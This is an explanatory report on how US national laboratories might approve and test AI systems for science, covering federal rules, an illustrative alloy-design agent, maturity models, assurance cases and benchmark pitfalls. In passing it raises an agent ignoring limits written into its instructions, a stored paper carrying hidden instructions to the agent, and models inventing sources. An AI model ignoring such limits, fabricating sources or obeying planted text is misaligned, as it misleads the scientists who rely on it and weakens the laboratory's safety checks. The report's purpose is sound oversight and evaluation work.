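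| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Seven characteristics | Voluntary | Any organisation | None; each organisation sets its own risk tolerance |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Safe, secure and trustworthy, with no definition of the last | Revoked January 2025 | Agencies and some developers | None; a computing figure triggered reporting |
| National security memorandum (2024) | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Unclear | AI for national security | No numerical one |
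| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Trustworthy and secure, without a definition of trustworthy | Never enacted | DOE and its laboratories | None; a parameter count for frontier AI |
| M-25-21 (2025) | Trustworthy, secure and accountable; seven practices for high-impact AI | Binding on agencies | Excludes most research, national security systems and, on the usual reading, contractor-run facilities | "Appropriate level", with no figure |
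| M-25-22 (2025) | Purchasing terms on data, competition and performance | Binding on agencies | AI contracts from solicitations on or after 30 September 2025 | None |
| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 (2025) | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Binding on agencies, and on vendors through contracts | Language models that agencies buy; excludes national security systems | Four kinds of document, no score |
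| Genesis order (2025) | Security and provenance; no use of "trustworthy" | Binding on DOE | The American Science and Security Platform | None |
| DOE acquisition letter (2026) | Explainability, fairness, robustness, safety, privacy and security | Binding on DOE's buyers | AI purchases; excludes laboratory management contracts and national security systems | Buyers must set one; the guidance gives no figure |
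| NSPM-11 (2026) | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | Presidential directive | National security agencies | None in the Congressional Research Service summary |

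## Stating the use, the cost of error and the claims to be proved

No federal text sets a pass mark for AI systems, so whoever approves one at a laboratory has to choose the mark, and can do so sensibly only for a particular use. Approval should therefore cover a system in a stated use, with its tools, its users and the checks on its output, and it should lapse if any of these changes. A laboratory that approved only "the model" could not tell when the approval had lapsed.

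Laboratories already treat simulations this way. At Sandia National Laboratories (2017), the first task in checking a simulation is to work out its requirements and limits for the specific intended use. The intended use is easier to overlook with a language model, because people type every kind of request into the same window. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025) gives the example of an analyst who asks ChatGPT questions about nuclear science while judging whether reports accord with nonproliferation agreements. ChatGPT might do well on general science but worse on nuclear science, and the analyst could misjudge a report even after getting correct answers. High scores on general science questions are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT will improve the analyst's judgements.

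### Writing the use down

A use statement should let someone unfamiliar with the project decide whether the approval covers a given piece of work. It needs to state the task, users, tools, permissions, operating limits and who checks the output. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that developers specify exactly which quantities the model must predict and how test conditions differ from conditions of use.

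The table gives a use statement for an imaginary agent that plans simulations, runs them on a laboratory supercomputer and proposes alloys for a robotic laboratory to make. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry for the alloy agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Task | Propose nickel-based alloys that stay strong at 700 °C, each with a predicted strength and an error range |
| System | One frozen version of an open-weight language model on laboratory computers, with its instructions and tools |
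| Users | Twelve trained materials scientists on one project |
| Tools | A stored collection of papers, a materials database, two simulation codes and a form for sending recipes to the robotic laboratory |
| Permissions | Read the papers and database, write to one project folder, submit jobs to one supercomputer queue; no internet access and no direct control of robots |
| Operating limits | Six approved elements, samples of up to 50 grams, furnace temperatures of up to 1,600 °C, 2,000 node-hours of computing per proposal |
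| Checks | A scientist who did not start the run approves each recipe; a separate furnace controller rejects settings outside the limits |
| Outside the use | Choosing an alloy for a reactor or aircraft part; any work with radioactive or highly toxic metals |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or sooner if anyone changes the model, tools or permissions |

The entry on checks is probably the hardest to write honestly. A scientist can spot a forbidden element in a recipe within seconds, but would have to open the simulation's input files to see that the agent had chosen the wrong crystal structure. The statement should therefore specify what the checker looks at and how much time the job allows for checking. The operating limits also need enforcement outside the model, such as a controller that cuts the power if the temperature gets too high, because the model may not follow a limit written into its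 instructions.

The list of excluded uses matters because people elsewhere may want to use the results in ways the approval does not support. For example, if the agent finds a promising alloy, an engineer may want to put it in a pump.

### Grading uses by the cost of an undetected error

Few laboratories could write and test a statement this detailed for every question a scientist asks a chatbot, so they need to grade their uses of AI. OMB's high-impact category only separates uses that need OMB's minimum practices from uses that don't. The most useful basis for grading is the harm an unnoticed error would cause, since people can often correct the errors they notice.

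The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have suggested a way to do this. Their non-binding paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), sorts AI uses by how badly a failure could affect safety or security and by how much the AI does without people. If a failure could be serious but someone has time to verify the output before acting on it, the regulators call for a robust verification process. If there isn't time, the AI has to work properly, or a more robust system has to contain the failure.

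Sandia had graded simulations in a similar way. Pilch (2006) expected the least rigour from scoping studies, more from design support, more again from simulations that inform a decision, and the most from simulations that a decision rests on. The same AI calculation could therefore need much more evidence if an official had no other basis for a decision.

A literature assistant, which finds and summarises papers, belongs near the bottom of the scale. If it misreports a paper, a scientist who opens the paper will probably notice and may lose an afternoon. This supports asking for only light evidence, such as spot checks by users. But a scientist can't check a paper that the assistant failed to find, and thousands of staff who share the assistant would all miss it. A wrong melting point could also pass from a summary into a simulation. The regulators describe a comparable chain of events at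 a power station, where an AI tool recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts extra demand on its safety systems.

An agent that controls a robotic laboratory could spoil a month of samples, overheat a furnace or injure a technician before anyone checks on it. More evidence is needed if the robots run overnight, handle reactive chemicals or accept commands without a person's approval. Less may be enough if the quantities are small, a locked enclosure keeps people out and simple hardware limits the temperature. The regulators recommend combining AI with the simplest possible safety technology, because engineers can analyse how a simple device fails. They also consider the benefits. For example, a robot that handles hazardous material in a glove box might spare its operators a dose of radiation while adding a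 negligible risk of damaging the box. The alloy agent would need somewhat less evidence than one with direct control, because a scientist approves each recipe.

A calculation that supports a nuclear safety decision should face the strictest requirements. Suppose an AI system calculates the peak temperature of reactor fuel in an accident, and its answer is 150 degrees too low. The error has no visible effect and could remain in a safety document for years. The main argument for asking less of the AI is that there is time to check the work, and qualified analysts can repeat the calculation with an established code. This holds only if they do repeat it. Reviewers who start from a fluent, well-formatted draft may look for slips in the text instead of asking whether the method was right.

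DOE has already tried AI on work of this kind. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a tool from the company Everstar turned preliminary safety documents for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a chapter of a licence application. The tool produced 208 pages in about a day, while a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert reviewer found the result consistent with a "Revision 0" document (a first draft). The tool sometimes had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range. An operator may leave the operating range without danger but must not cross a safety limit, so confusing the two could be serious. DOE's nuclear office wants AI to write drafts and experts to refine and review them, which would make the reviewers the main defence against such errors. The demonstration used openly available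 documents and did not support an actual licence. DOE did not publish an error rate, which could have shown how much review a real application would need.

### Sandia's Trust Calibration Maturity Model

Once a laboratory has stated and graded a use, it needs to know how much evidence already exists. Steinmetz and colleagues at Sandia and Los Alamos built a scoring scheme for this, the Trust Calibration Maturity Model. They use "calibration" to mean that a user should trust a system as much as it deserves and no more.

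An expert who knows the system first names the user and the task, then scores five dimensions separately from 1 to 4. Level 1 means that nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps the user. Level 2 requires basic steps, level 3 requires systematic analysis, and level 4 requires comprehensive analysis that also covers the people who work with the AI. For example, level 4 on performance requires someone to measure how well users do their own job with the system's help. A system gets a level only if it meets every criterion for that level.

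Steinmetz and colleagues tried the scheme on two systems. One was ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for a nonproliferation analyst with questions about nuclear science. The other was PhaseNet, a neural network that finds the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor recordings, for a seismologist studying seismic events in Italy.

| Dimension | What level 2 needs | What level 3 needs | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
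| Performance characterisation | A measurement on a similar task | Systematic measurement on the actual task, with at least one estimate of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Major sources of bias known; at least one measurement each of bias and robustness | Several measurements on the actual task; users know when not to use the system | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Users have a rough idea of how the system reaches an output | Users have an approximate but faithful idea, and developers probe the system methodically | 1 | 2 |
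| Safety and security | Protections exist but users cannot verify them; outsiders can see inputs | Protections have survived red-teaming; only trusted parties see inputs; training data sources are public to users | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | A working interface with training or documentation | Usability tests, full documentation and user feedback | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT scored only 2 for performance because nobody had measured it systematically on nuclear science and it gave users no measure of uncertainty. GPT-4 had done well on a public set of science questions, but the only public nuclear science test that Steinmetz and colleagues found had 100 questions. ChatGPT scored 1 for transparency because OpenAI keeps the weights private. It can explain an answer when asked, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4, so these scores are now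 useful only as an example of how the scheme works.

PhaseNet scored 3 for performance because researchers had tested it on Italian data and trained several copies to see how much their results varied. Its recall, the share of real wave arrivals it finds, was 0.80 ± 0.05. It scored 1 for bias and robustness because nobody had measured its robustness, although the researchers knew of some biases and had measured one kind. It also scored 1 for security, but security may matter little for a research tool that works on public recordings.

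A maturity rating does not show how good a system is. PhaseNet's rating of 3 means that scientists know its performance well, including that it misses about one arrival in five. A system with a well-measured error rate of 40% could get the same rating. The scheme also does not set the rating that a use requires, which depends on the consequences of error, or determine whether an official should approve the system. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. They published only these two worked examples and do not report whether different experts would give the same system the same ratings.

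The ratings still help to find gaps. A laboratory that wanted to use ChatGPT for a nuclear safety calculation in 2025 would have seen at once that it had no systematic test of ChatGPT on that task.

### How laboratories established trust in simulation codes

Sandia made a similar scale for simulation codes in 2007. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, by Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, rates six elements from 0 to 3: geometric detail, physics, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. At level 0, people rely mostly on personal judgement. Level 3 requires formal assessment, essentially all of it reviewed by independent outsiders. Sandia has applied the scale mainly to nuclear weapons simulations, according to Hills, Witkowski and colleagues in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability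 maturity model*.

Oberkampf and colleagues deny that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better, and that an excellent scientist's reputation can support a large analysis. A laboratory should be equally wary of trusting an AI system because its model is the most capable available or comes from a respected company. Neither the scale nor the later AI scheme shows whether predictions are accurate enough for the job.

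Most simulation codes solve equations approximately by dividing space into a grid. *Code verification* checks that the program solves its equations correctly. In one common method, the programmer picks a solution, works out a problem that it solves exactly, and runs the code on that problem. The programmer then checks whether the error shrinks at the rate expected from theory as the grid becomes finer. If the error is proportional to *h*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *h* is the grid spacing and *p* is the order of the method, halving the spacing should divide the error by 2<sup>*p*</sup>. For a second-order method, an error of 8% should fall to 2% after one halving and 0.5% after two. If the first halving reduces it only to 4%, there may be a bug, or the grid may still be too coarse.

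*Solution verification* estimates the numerical error in the solution to a realistic problem whose exact answer is unknown, often by comparing results from successively finer grids. *Validation* compares the results with real-world measurements. These measurements must be separate from those used to adjust the model, and the comparison must suit the purpose.

*Uncertainty quantification* combines the errors from the inputs, the numerical method and the physics to estimate how far off a prediction might be. This matters most when the prediction goes beyond the data. Jakeman and colleagues use the example of a Greenland glacier. Scientists could fit a model to the glacier's surface speed, validate it on the recent retreat of the line where the ice meets the sea bed, and use it to forecast ice loss by 2100. No measurements exist for 2100, so besides matching the last decade's data, they would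 have to estimate how much the error grows by then.

### Which assumptions fail for a language model

Jakeman and colleagues discuss neural networks that predict physical systems, for which several of the usual methods already work poorly. For most such networks, there is no known theoretical rate at which the error should shrink. There is also no general rule for how to enlarge a network as the training data grow, and the error often stops falling because training has settled on a solution that is not the best one. A network therefore has errors that an ordinary simulation lacks, caused by limited training data and imperfect training. Jakeman and colleagues recommend training on different samples and from different random starting points, and reporting how much the error varies.

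A laboratory could do this with a small network that predicts ice speeds. It could hardly retrain a frontier language model ten times, and with a commercial model it could not retrain it even once. Language models break other assumptions too:

- *A specification.* A simulation code has equations to solve, so a tester can say what correct output would be. No equation defines the correct response to "suggest a stronger alloy".
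- *A known range of inputs.* An engineer can see that a code validated up to 800 °C is now running at 1,000 °C. With text, it is hard to say which requests resemble the tests, and a change of wording may matter more than a change of temperature.
- *Repeatability.* Many simulation codes give nearly the same result for the same input. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so one run may succeed where the next fails.
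- *A fixed version.* A laboratory can archive a code, but the company that hosts a commercial model can replace it.
- *Visible failure.* A simulation that goes wrong may crash or produce a negative density. A wrong paragraph can read as well as a correct one.

The older methods still cover part of the alloy agent. Its language model plans the work, but ordinary simulation codes calculate the strength, and the laboratory can verify and validate those codes as it always has. The new doubt is whether the agent picked the right code, gave it sensible inputs and read the output correctly. Designers can make the agent easier to check by leaving as many calculations as possible to codes that people already know how to check.

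### DOE's rules for safety software

Unlike the OMB memoranda, DOE's quality order, Order 414.1F, binds laboratory contractors through their contracts. The current version, the Department of Energy's *Quality Assurance* (2026), dates from 5 August 2026. Under its *graded approach*, the amount of analysis and paperwork should match the work's importance to safety and security, the size of any hazard, the facility's mission and similar factors. The organisation must document its reasons for the grading and may not use it to escape a requirement altogether.

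Some of the order's general criteria apply to all work for DOE and suit AI well. People who did not do the design work must verify or validate its products, and inspectors must use established acceptance criteria. A separate part of the order covers safety software, which includes at least any software cited in a DOE-approved safety analysis, a hazard analysis approved by a laboratory's directorate, or another documented safety analysis. Laboratories must inventory such software, control it throughout its life and follow suitable engineering standards.

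The new order's software rules are narrower than the previous ones. Order 414.1E, the Department of Energy's *Quality Assurance* (2024), applied graded rules to all software and required laboratories to track at least the software important to their mission or to nuclear safety. The literature assistant would probably fall outside the new rules. The alloy agent would too, unless someone cited it in a hazard analysis for the robotic laboratory or the laboratory chose to include it.

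DOE has also reduced its reliance on NQA-1, the main US standard for nuclear quality assurance. Order 414.1D (Department of Energy, 2011) required NQA-1 under stated conditions. The 2024 order made it only the preferred standard for the more hazardous nuclear facilities. The 2026 order does not name it and lets organisations choose a suitable standard. A contractor's quality programme now also counts as approved if DOE does not respond within 30 days, down from 90. These changes may save a good deal of paperwork, but they leave more to each laboratory's judgement.

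An official who wants to know which rules apply to a laboratory has to read its contract. An older version of the rules stays in force under that contract until the parties change it, so two laboratories could be working under different rules for the same software.

The 2026 order has no provisions specific to AI, and its definition of safety software could miss some important uses. If a language model writes the input file for an accident code, the safety analysis will cite the code but may not mention the model. A sensible laboratory would treat the model as safety software, since a wrong input can do as much harm as a bug in the code. The order permits this but does not clearly require it.

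### How an assurance case works

An assurance case explains why an official should accept a system, which test results, maturity scores and quality records do not do by themselves. The best-known kind is the safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case covers one application in one operating environment, so it must start with a statement of the use.

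A case has four parts. The *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false. The *evidence* is a test result, record or analysis. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, and an *objection* is a specific reason it might not. Suppose the claim is that the alloy furnace will not exceed 1,600 °C. The evidence might be 200 tests in which the controller cut the power in time. The argument would be that the tests included every way of requesting more heat, and that the agent cannot alter the controller. Someone might object that the temperature sensor could drift, and the laboratory could reply with a second sensor and a calibration schedule.

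People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI template that supports the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone, so a reader has to guess why the tests would be enough. The claim is also too strong, because no finite set of tests can prove there is no risk.

Their larger complaint is that AI developers tend to write the safety case after building the system, and argue that the system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe largely because engineers reduced its hazards at each stage of design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Developers should likewise begin a safety case by listing hazards and continue it until the system is retired. Argonne could follow this advice for AuroraGPT. For a commercial model, whose design records stay with the company,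 the case will have to rely more on testing and on the controls around the model.

### The case for the alloy agent

The top claim for the imaginary agent is that, for twelve months, it is acceptable for proposing alloys to the robotic laboratory within its use statement. Four claims support it, and their numbers are again illustrative:

- *Correctness.* For alloys made from the six approved elements, the measured strength falls within the agent's stated error range at least 90% of the time, and the range extends no more than 15% either side of the prediction.
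- *Reliability.* When scientists repeat a request, the agent completes the whole workflow without a serious undetected error in at least 95% of runs.
- *Hazard.* Dangerous recipes and actions outside the agent's permissions are rare, and the surrounding checks stop them before they cause harm.
- *Security.* Attackers of the kind that the laboratory expects to face cannot alter or steal the model and its data, or use the agent to reach other computers.

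Without the limit on the error range, an agent could meet the first target by making its ranges enormous. The number of tests needed to support a figure such as 95% has to be worked out statistically. There is no evidence yet for any of the claims.

The argument for the top claim needs all four supporting claims. For instance, if an attacker changes the model, earlier tests of its correctness no longer apply. The four claims do not show that the alloy project is worth its cost, which is a separate decision.

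### Confirmation bias and recorded objections

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to reach a conclusion they already want. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies research on motivated reasoning to AI developers and gives the example of a company that hopes to show its model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Its staff might unintentionally choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal this ability. Overconfidence and groupthink can have similar effects. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. They also cite a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. They reply that making a case properly involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, although this would not stop a team from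 collecting it selectively.

The usual remedy is to write the objections, called *defeaters*, into the case. Each one identifies a way a claim could be false or its evidence misleading. The team then has to answer it with further evidence, weaken the claim or leave the doubt on record. One defeater in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* is that evaluators may bias their tasks under pressure, so the method can also cover the testers' conduct.

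For the alloy agent, the first objections are easy to find. The language model's training data may have included the measured strengths of the test alloys. The repeated runs may be shorter than real projects, which leave more time for errors to build up. The scientist who approves recipes may stop reading them closely after seeing many good ones. A stored paper could also contain hidden instructions to the agent.

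A team can still overlook the damaging objections and record only weak ones that it knows how to answer. Recording objections works better if people with no stake in approval can add them and only those people can close them. If an objection remains open, the approving official should either accept that risk in writing or narrow the use until the objection no longer applies.

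## Testing whether the scientific answers are correct

The alloy agent's correctness claim is that measured strengths fall within its stated error ranges at least 90% of the time. Checking this requires making alloys and pulling them apart in a hot furnace, which is slow and expensive. Laboratories therefore begin with cheaper tests and save the experiments for systems that do well on them. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive, a tester can ask questions with known answers, have experts mark work on open problems, run complete workflows, and check new predictions by simulation or experiment.

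For its AuroraGPT project, Argonne developed a method that covers much of this range. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four parts: multiple-choice questions, open-response problems, "lab-style" experiments and "field-style" experiments. None of these requires a new measurement. In a lab-style experiment, an expert works through a research problem with several models and marks each response. A field-style experiment collects many ordinary conversations between scientists and a model and analyses them in bulk.

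### Questions with known answers

The cheapest tests use a program to compare a model's answers with an answer key. A laboratory can repeat such a test within hours whenever a company changes its model. The score shows whether the model knows the facts and standard methods of a field, so laboratories can use it to rule models out. It does not show whether the model would notice bad data or be right about something nobody has measured yet.

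Field-specific questions can reveal differences between models that general tests miss. On Argonne's astronomy questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.0%, GPT-4o 80.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 77.6%, while general tests separated the three less clearly. Argonne also had GPT-4 write 752 questions from United Nations climate reports. GPT-4o answered 87% of them correctly, and Microsoft's smaller Phi 4 answered 54%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because a related model wrote the questions, although Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the astronomy questions and scored lowest of the three on them.

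Argonne recruited 140 of its own researchers to create a harder set of questions, called AI4S. By February 2025, reviewers had assessed 317 questions and accepted 254. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 20%, which is what guessing would give with five options. The larger 70B version scored 26%, compared with 49% on GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. Cappello and colleagues conclude that AI4S is the harder test. But the question-writers could try their drafts on models such as Llama 3 to make sure they were difficult enough, which would lower Llama's score however good the questions were. For questions with more than one review, the agreement rate on whether to accept them was only 61%.

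SciCode, another part of EAIRA, requires models to write code rather than answer multiple-choice questions. It has 80 research programming problems divided into 338 steps, and testers run the code to see if it works. The leading models of the time completed many of the steps but solved only 7.7% of the problems in full, partly because mistakes in early steps carried over into later ones.

Researchers from Argonne and the University of Illinois later led work on a physics test that is much harder to pass by guessing or memory. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 unpublished problems from more than 50 physicists, who compare them to warm-up research exercises for new graduate students. Most answers are long decimals or complicated formulas that a program can check. GPT-5 solved 5.7% of the full problems, and 12.6% when it could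 run code and search the web. It did better on some of the 190 smaller tasks the physicists had divided the problems into.

### Open problems marked by experts

Many useful questions, such as how to grow a thin film of a new material, have no single correct answer. An expert can grade the response, give credit for sound reasoning and catch subtle mistakes. However, experts are expensive, they disagree, and they cannot know whether an untried proposal will work.

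ALDbench, EAIRA's test on materials, covers atomic layer deposition, a way of building a film one atomic layer at a time. Six experts wrote the questions and seven graded GPT-4o's responses. The average quality was 3.7 out of 5, but 36% of the questions received at least one below-average score, and the graders found at least five cases where the model made something up. Quality tended to fall as questions became harder, and accuracy fell as they became more specific. This is worrying for something like the alloy agent, because materials scientists would mostly ask it hard, specific questions.

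The first three lab-style experiments took about 20 hours and 100 prompts. In one of them, models had to work out how to save copies of a large AI model during training without delaying the training. A paper published a few months earlier contained the solution. Perplexity Pro, which searches the web, found the paper and got mostly A grades. Claude 3 and Llama 3 405B got an F for the literature search because they invented material. Perplexity Pro's grades therefore reflect its ability to find a solution more than its ability to devise one. The experiment was better at tracking progress, as GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key idea and the newer o1-preview needed one. Each experiment had only one expert, so it is hard to tell how much the grades depended on who gave them.

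Argonne's field-style session in November 2024 recorded 180 conversations between its researchers and o1-preview. Half of the researchers rated the solutions as strong or exceptional, and 21% found them notably novel. The researchers gave these ratings at the end of the session, before they could have tested most of the solutions. The ratings show that the researchers found the model useful, but they don't show how often it was right.

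### Complete workflows

A model that answers tidy questions well may not help much in a laboratory. *SciWorkBench* (2026) makes this criticism of existing tests, which often give a model clean or artificial data and a well-defined analysis to run. In real work, the data are messy, and a scientist must also decide what to analyse, whether to trust the data, which assumptions are reasonable and what the evidence can support. Workflow tests are meant to include these decisions.

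*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gives an agent a fixed number of experiments and lets it choose what to measure in each round. In five of its six campaigns, the results come from published measurements. One campaign looks for materials with a suitable coercivity, or resistance to demagnetisation. The agent can test 64 of 604 candidates, and 20 of the 604 are good enough, so an agent that chose at random would find about two (64 × 20 ÷ 604). In a campaign on enzymes that cut DNA or RNA, 3,954 of 20,000 candidates qualify and the agent can test 384, so random choice would find about 76. Ten successes would therefore be much better than chance in the coercivity campaign but much worse in the enzyme campaign. A laboratory that reports how many good materials its agent found should also report how many a random or simple search would have found.

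Replay keeps the test close to real measurements, but the agent can only choose candidates that someone has already measured. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) instead lets agents design their own experiments. A second AI agent simulates the laboratory, using real laboratory records and calculators built from them to work out what each experiment would have shown. The 52 tasks allow more than 100 types of experimental action, and the score measures how well the tested agent's report matches a hidden answer from the records. The simulated results can be wrong, especially for experiments quite unlike those in the records.

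Both designs can show whether an agent plans sensibly, learns from results and reaches a conclusion already known to be correct, but not whether its predictions about materials nobody has made will be correct.

### Predictions checked by physics, simulation or experiment

A program can reject some wrong answers at once because they break a physical law. The proportions of an alloy's ingredients must add up to 100%, and no power plant can turn more heat into electricity than thermodynamics allows. These checks take almost no computing time, so a laboratory can run them on every answer. An answer that passes can still be wrong, since an alloy recipe can add up to 100% and still produce a metal that cracks.

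An independent solver can check more if scientists know the equations and can solve them accurately. If an agent calculates how heat spreads through a metal block, a tester can check whether the solution satisfies the heat equation, or solve the same problem with another code. The other code should use a different method and come from different programmers, because related codes may share a bug. Even unrelated codes can agree on a wrong answer if they share a bad assumption, such as that the metal has no tiny cracks. In the terms laboratories use for simulations, the second code helps with verification but does not replace validation.

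Only an experiment can show whether an answer is correct when the equations are incomplete, too hard to solve, or missing an important input. For example, the strength of a nickel alloy at 700 °C depends on microscopic particles that form during heat treatment and on impurities in the particular batch, and a simulation can't fully predict either from the recipe. The experiment must also test the specific claim being made. A ten-minute pull test shows how strong the alloy is when hot, but not whether it will stay strong for a year.

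Experiments go wrong too. If a furnace sensor reads 20 degrees low, an accurate prediction may look wrong. Scientists can guard against this by including a reference alloy of known strength in each batch. They should also record the agent's prediction before taking the measurement, so that nobody can adjust the prediction afterwards.

### How DOE plans to judge the Genesis models

The Department of Energy describes success for Genesis-Science-1 in terms of complete workflows. The agent must take the work from planning to a final report, change course if new evidence calls for it, recover if a tool fails, and keep a record that other researchers can examine. Experts then decide whether the result is sound and whether there is enough evidence for someone else to reproduce it. Arcee AI is particularly interested in workflows that standard AI evaluations represent poorly.

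These criteria are much closer to laboratory work than a quiz score is, and testers could turn each into a fairly objective test. They could add a measurement that contradicts the agent's first hypothesis and see whether the plan changes, or crash a simulation halfway through and see whether the agent recovers. They could also give the record to a scientist who took no part in the run and ask her to reproduce the result.

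An agent could pass all these tests and still reach a wrong conclusion, because a wrong calculation can be reproducible. Experts therefore have to judge whether the result is sound. The published criteria do not specify how many experts will judge each run, what happens if they disagree, or when they need a new experiment to decide.

The Genesis Mission's models team, which draws on all 17 laboratories, has a different list. DOE's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, promises open tools and benchmarks to test each model's robustness, generalizability, scientific validity and safety. It does not define these four properties, so the table gives their usual meanings, with an illustrative test of each for the alloy agent.

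| Property | Usual meaning | Possible test for the alloy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Changes that should not matter do not alter the answer | Give the same recipe by weight and by number of atoms |
| Generalizability | The model also works on cases unlike those in its training data | Ask about combinations of the approved elements that its training data did not include |
| Scientific validity | The results agree with physics and with measurements | Make the alloys and measure their strength |
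| Safety | The system does not cause harm or help others cause it | Ask for a recipe that breaks the operating limits |

A model can have some of these properties without the others. If it gives the same wrong strength however someone writes the recipe, it is robust but not valid. Another may be valid for familiar alloys but fail on new ones, which would make it a poor tool for discovery. Scientific validity matters most for correctness and is the most expensive of the four to test. DOE would do well to use both the criteria for Genesis-Science-1 and the models team's properties, because the criteria deal more with how an agent should work and the properties more with what its answers should be like.

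By late November 2026, DOE did not appear to have published any scores or pass marks under either list. Genesis-Science-1 was still in development. The models team plans a repository with a descriptive card for each model and agent, which would be a natural place for test results. DOE's *ModCon Townhall 040326 Slides* (2026) also list leaderboards among the ModCon consortium's planned deliverables. Leaderboards would help scientists choose between models, but the top-ranked model may still not be good enough for the job.

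### Test questions in the training data

A model may have seen the test questions during training, a problem known as contamination. It can then repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Keeping questions private is the usual defence. Zhu and colleagues keep the solutions to 70 of their 71 problems secret, and Cappello and colleagues plan to withhold a large part, perhaps 70%, of each new batch of AI4S questions.

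The Department of Energy is collecting training tasks and held-out evaluations for Genesis-Science-1 through the same contribution track, with the same deadlines, and the same organisation may supply both. If a laboratory contributes 50 problems from one simulation project for training and another 50 for testing, the model might do well on the test problems because they resemble the training problems. It would be safer to draw the test problems from projects that contributed nothing to training.

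### Wrong answer keys and faulty grading

A test can also make a model look much worse than it is. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists re-examine questions from six physics benchmarks, including CritPt, and decide whether each apparent mistake was the fault of the model, the grader, or the question and its answer key. In the three benchmarks that took questions from public sources, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), where *P* is the weight of a ball. The answer key had √6*P*/18, which is equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

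For CritPt, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 32.3% on 70 problems. The physicists audited the 56 problems they had the time and expertise to check, working out their own solutions because the official ones are secret. Under their marking, the model scored 82.6% on the original questions. After they repaired some questions and dropped two, it scored 87.5% on the remaining 54. The choice of problems cannot explain most of the difference. Even if the model had failed all 14 unaudited problems, it would have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the reported figure.

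The corrected scores on four of the other benchmarks are probably a little too high, because Ansari and colleagues audited only questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. This catches correct answers that the grader rejected but misses wrong answers that it accepted. Removing flawed questions only from those the model failed also tends to raise its score. The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts, shrank from 202 questions to 116, while the model's score on it rose from 47% to 79%.

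Keeping CritPt's solutions private protects the test from contamination but stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. A laboratory could get most of both benefits by letting a few independent experts check the key in confidence. It should also have someone review a sample of the answers marked correct, as well as those marked wrong.

### Graders that share the model's errors

Testers increasingly use one language model to mark another, because experts don't have time to read thousands of responses. According to Cappello and colleagues, such graders tend to favour longer answers, their own answers and whichever of two answers comes first, and are weak at marking mathematics. They may also share the tested model's mistakes. If both models learned the same wrong melting point from the same papers, the grader will mark the error as correct. A grader from another company may not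 help, since it may have learned from the same papers.

Argonne tried this approach on 125 of the conversations from its field-style session. Llama 3.3 70B graded o1-preview on 29 scientific skills and rated it strong on scientific knowledge but weak at weighing evidence and designing experiments. The result is plausible, but Cappello and colleagues treat it only as a proof of concept that people still need to check.

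*Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of agents on open research problems, usefully compares an automatic grader, which follows a written marking scheme, with criticisms made by experts. It measures what share of the experts' criticisms the marking scheme covers and how often the grader agrees with the experts on those criticisms. If the figures were 80% and 75%, for example, the grader would pick up only 60% of what the experts found wrong.

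### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Scientists can work with a system that is sometimes wrong if it gives a good indication of when it is likely to be wrong. A system is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model answers 200 questions about alloys and states its confidence in each answer.

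| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The average stated confidence is (50 × 60% + 50 × 80% + 100 × 95%) ÷ 200, or 82.5%. The actual accuracy is 144 ÷ 200, or 72%, so the model is overconfident by 10.5 percentage points on average. The overconfidence is greatest in the 95% answers, where a scientist would expect 5 errors in 100 and get 20. The laboratory could correct for this by reading "95%" as 80%, but only while the model and the kind of question stay the same.

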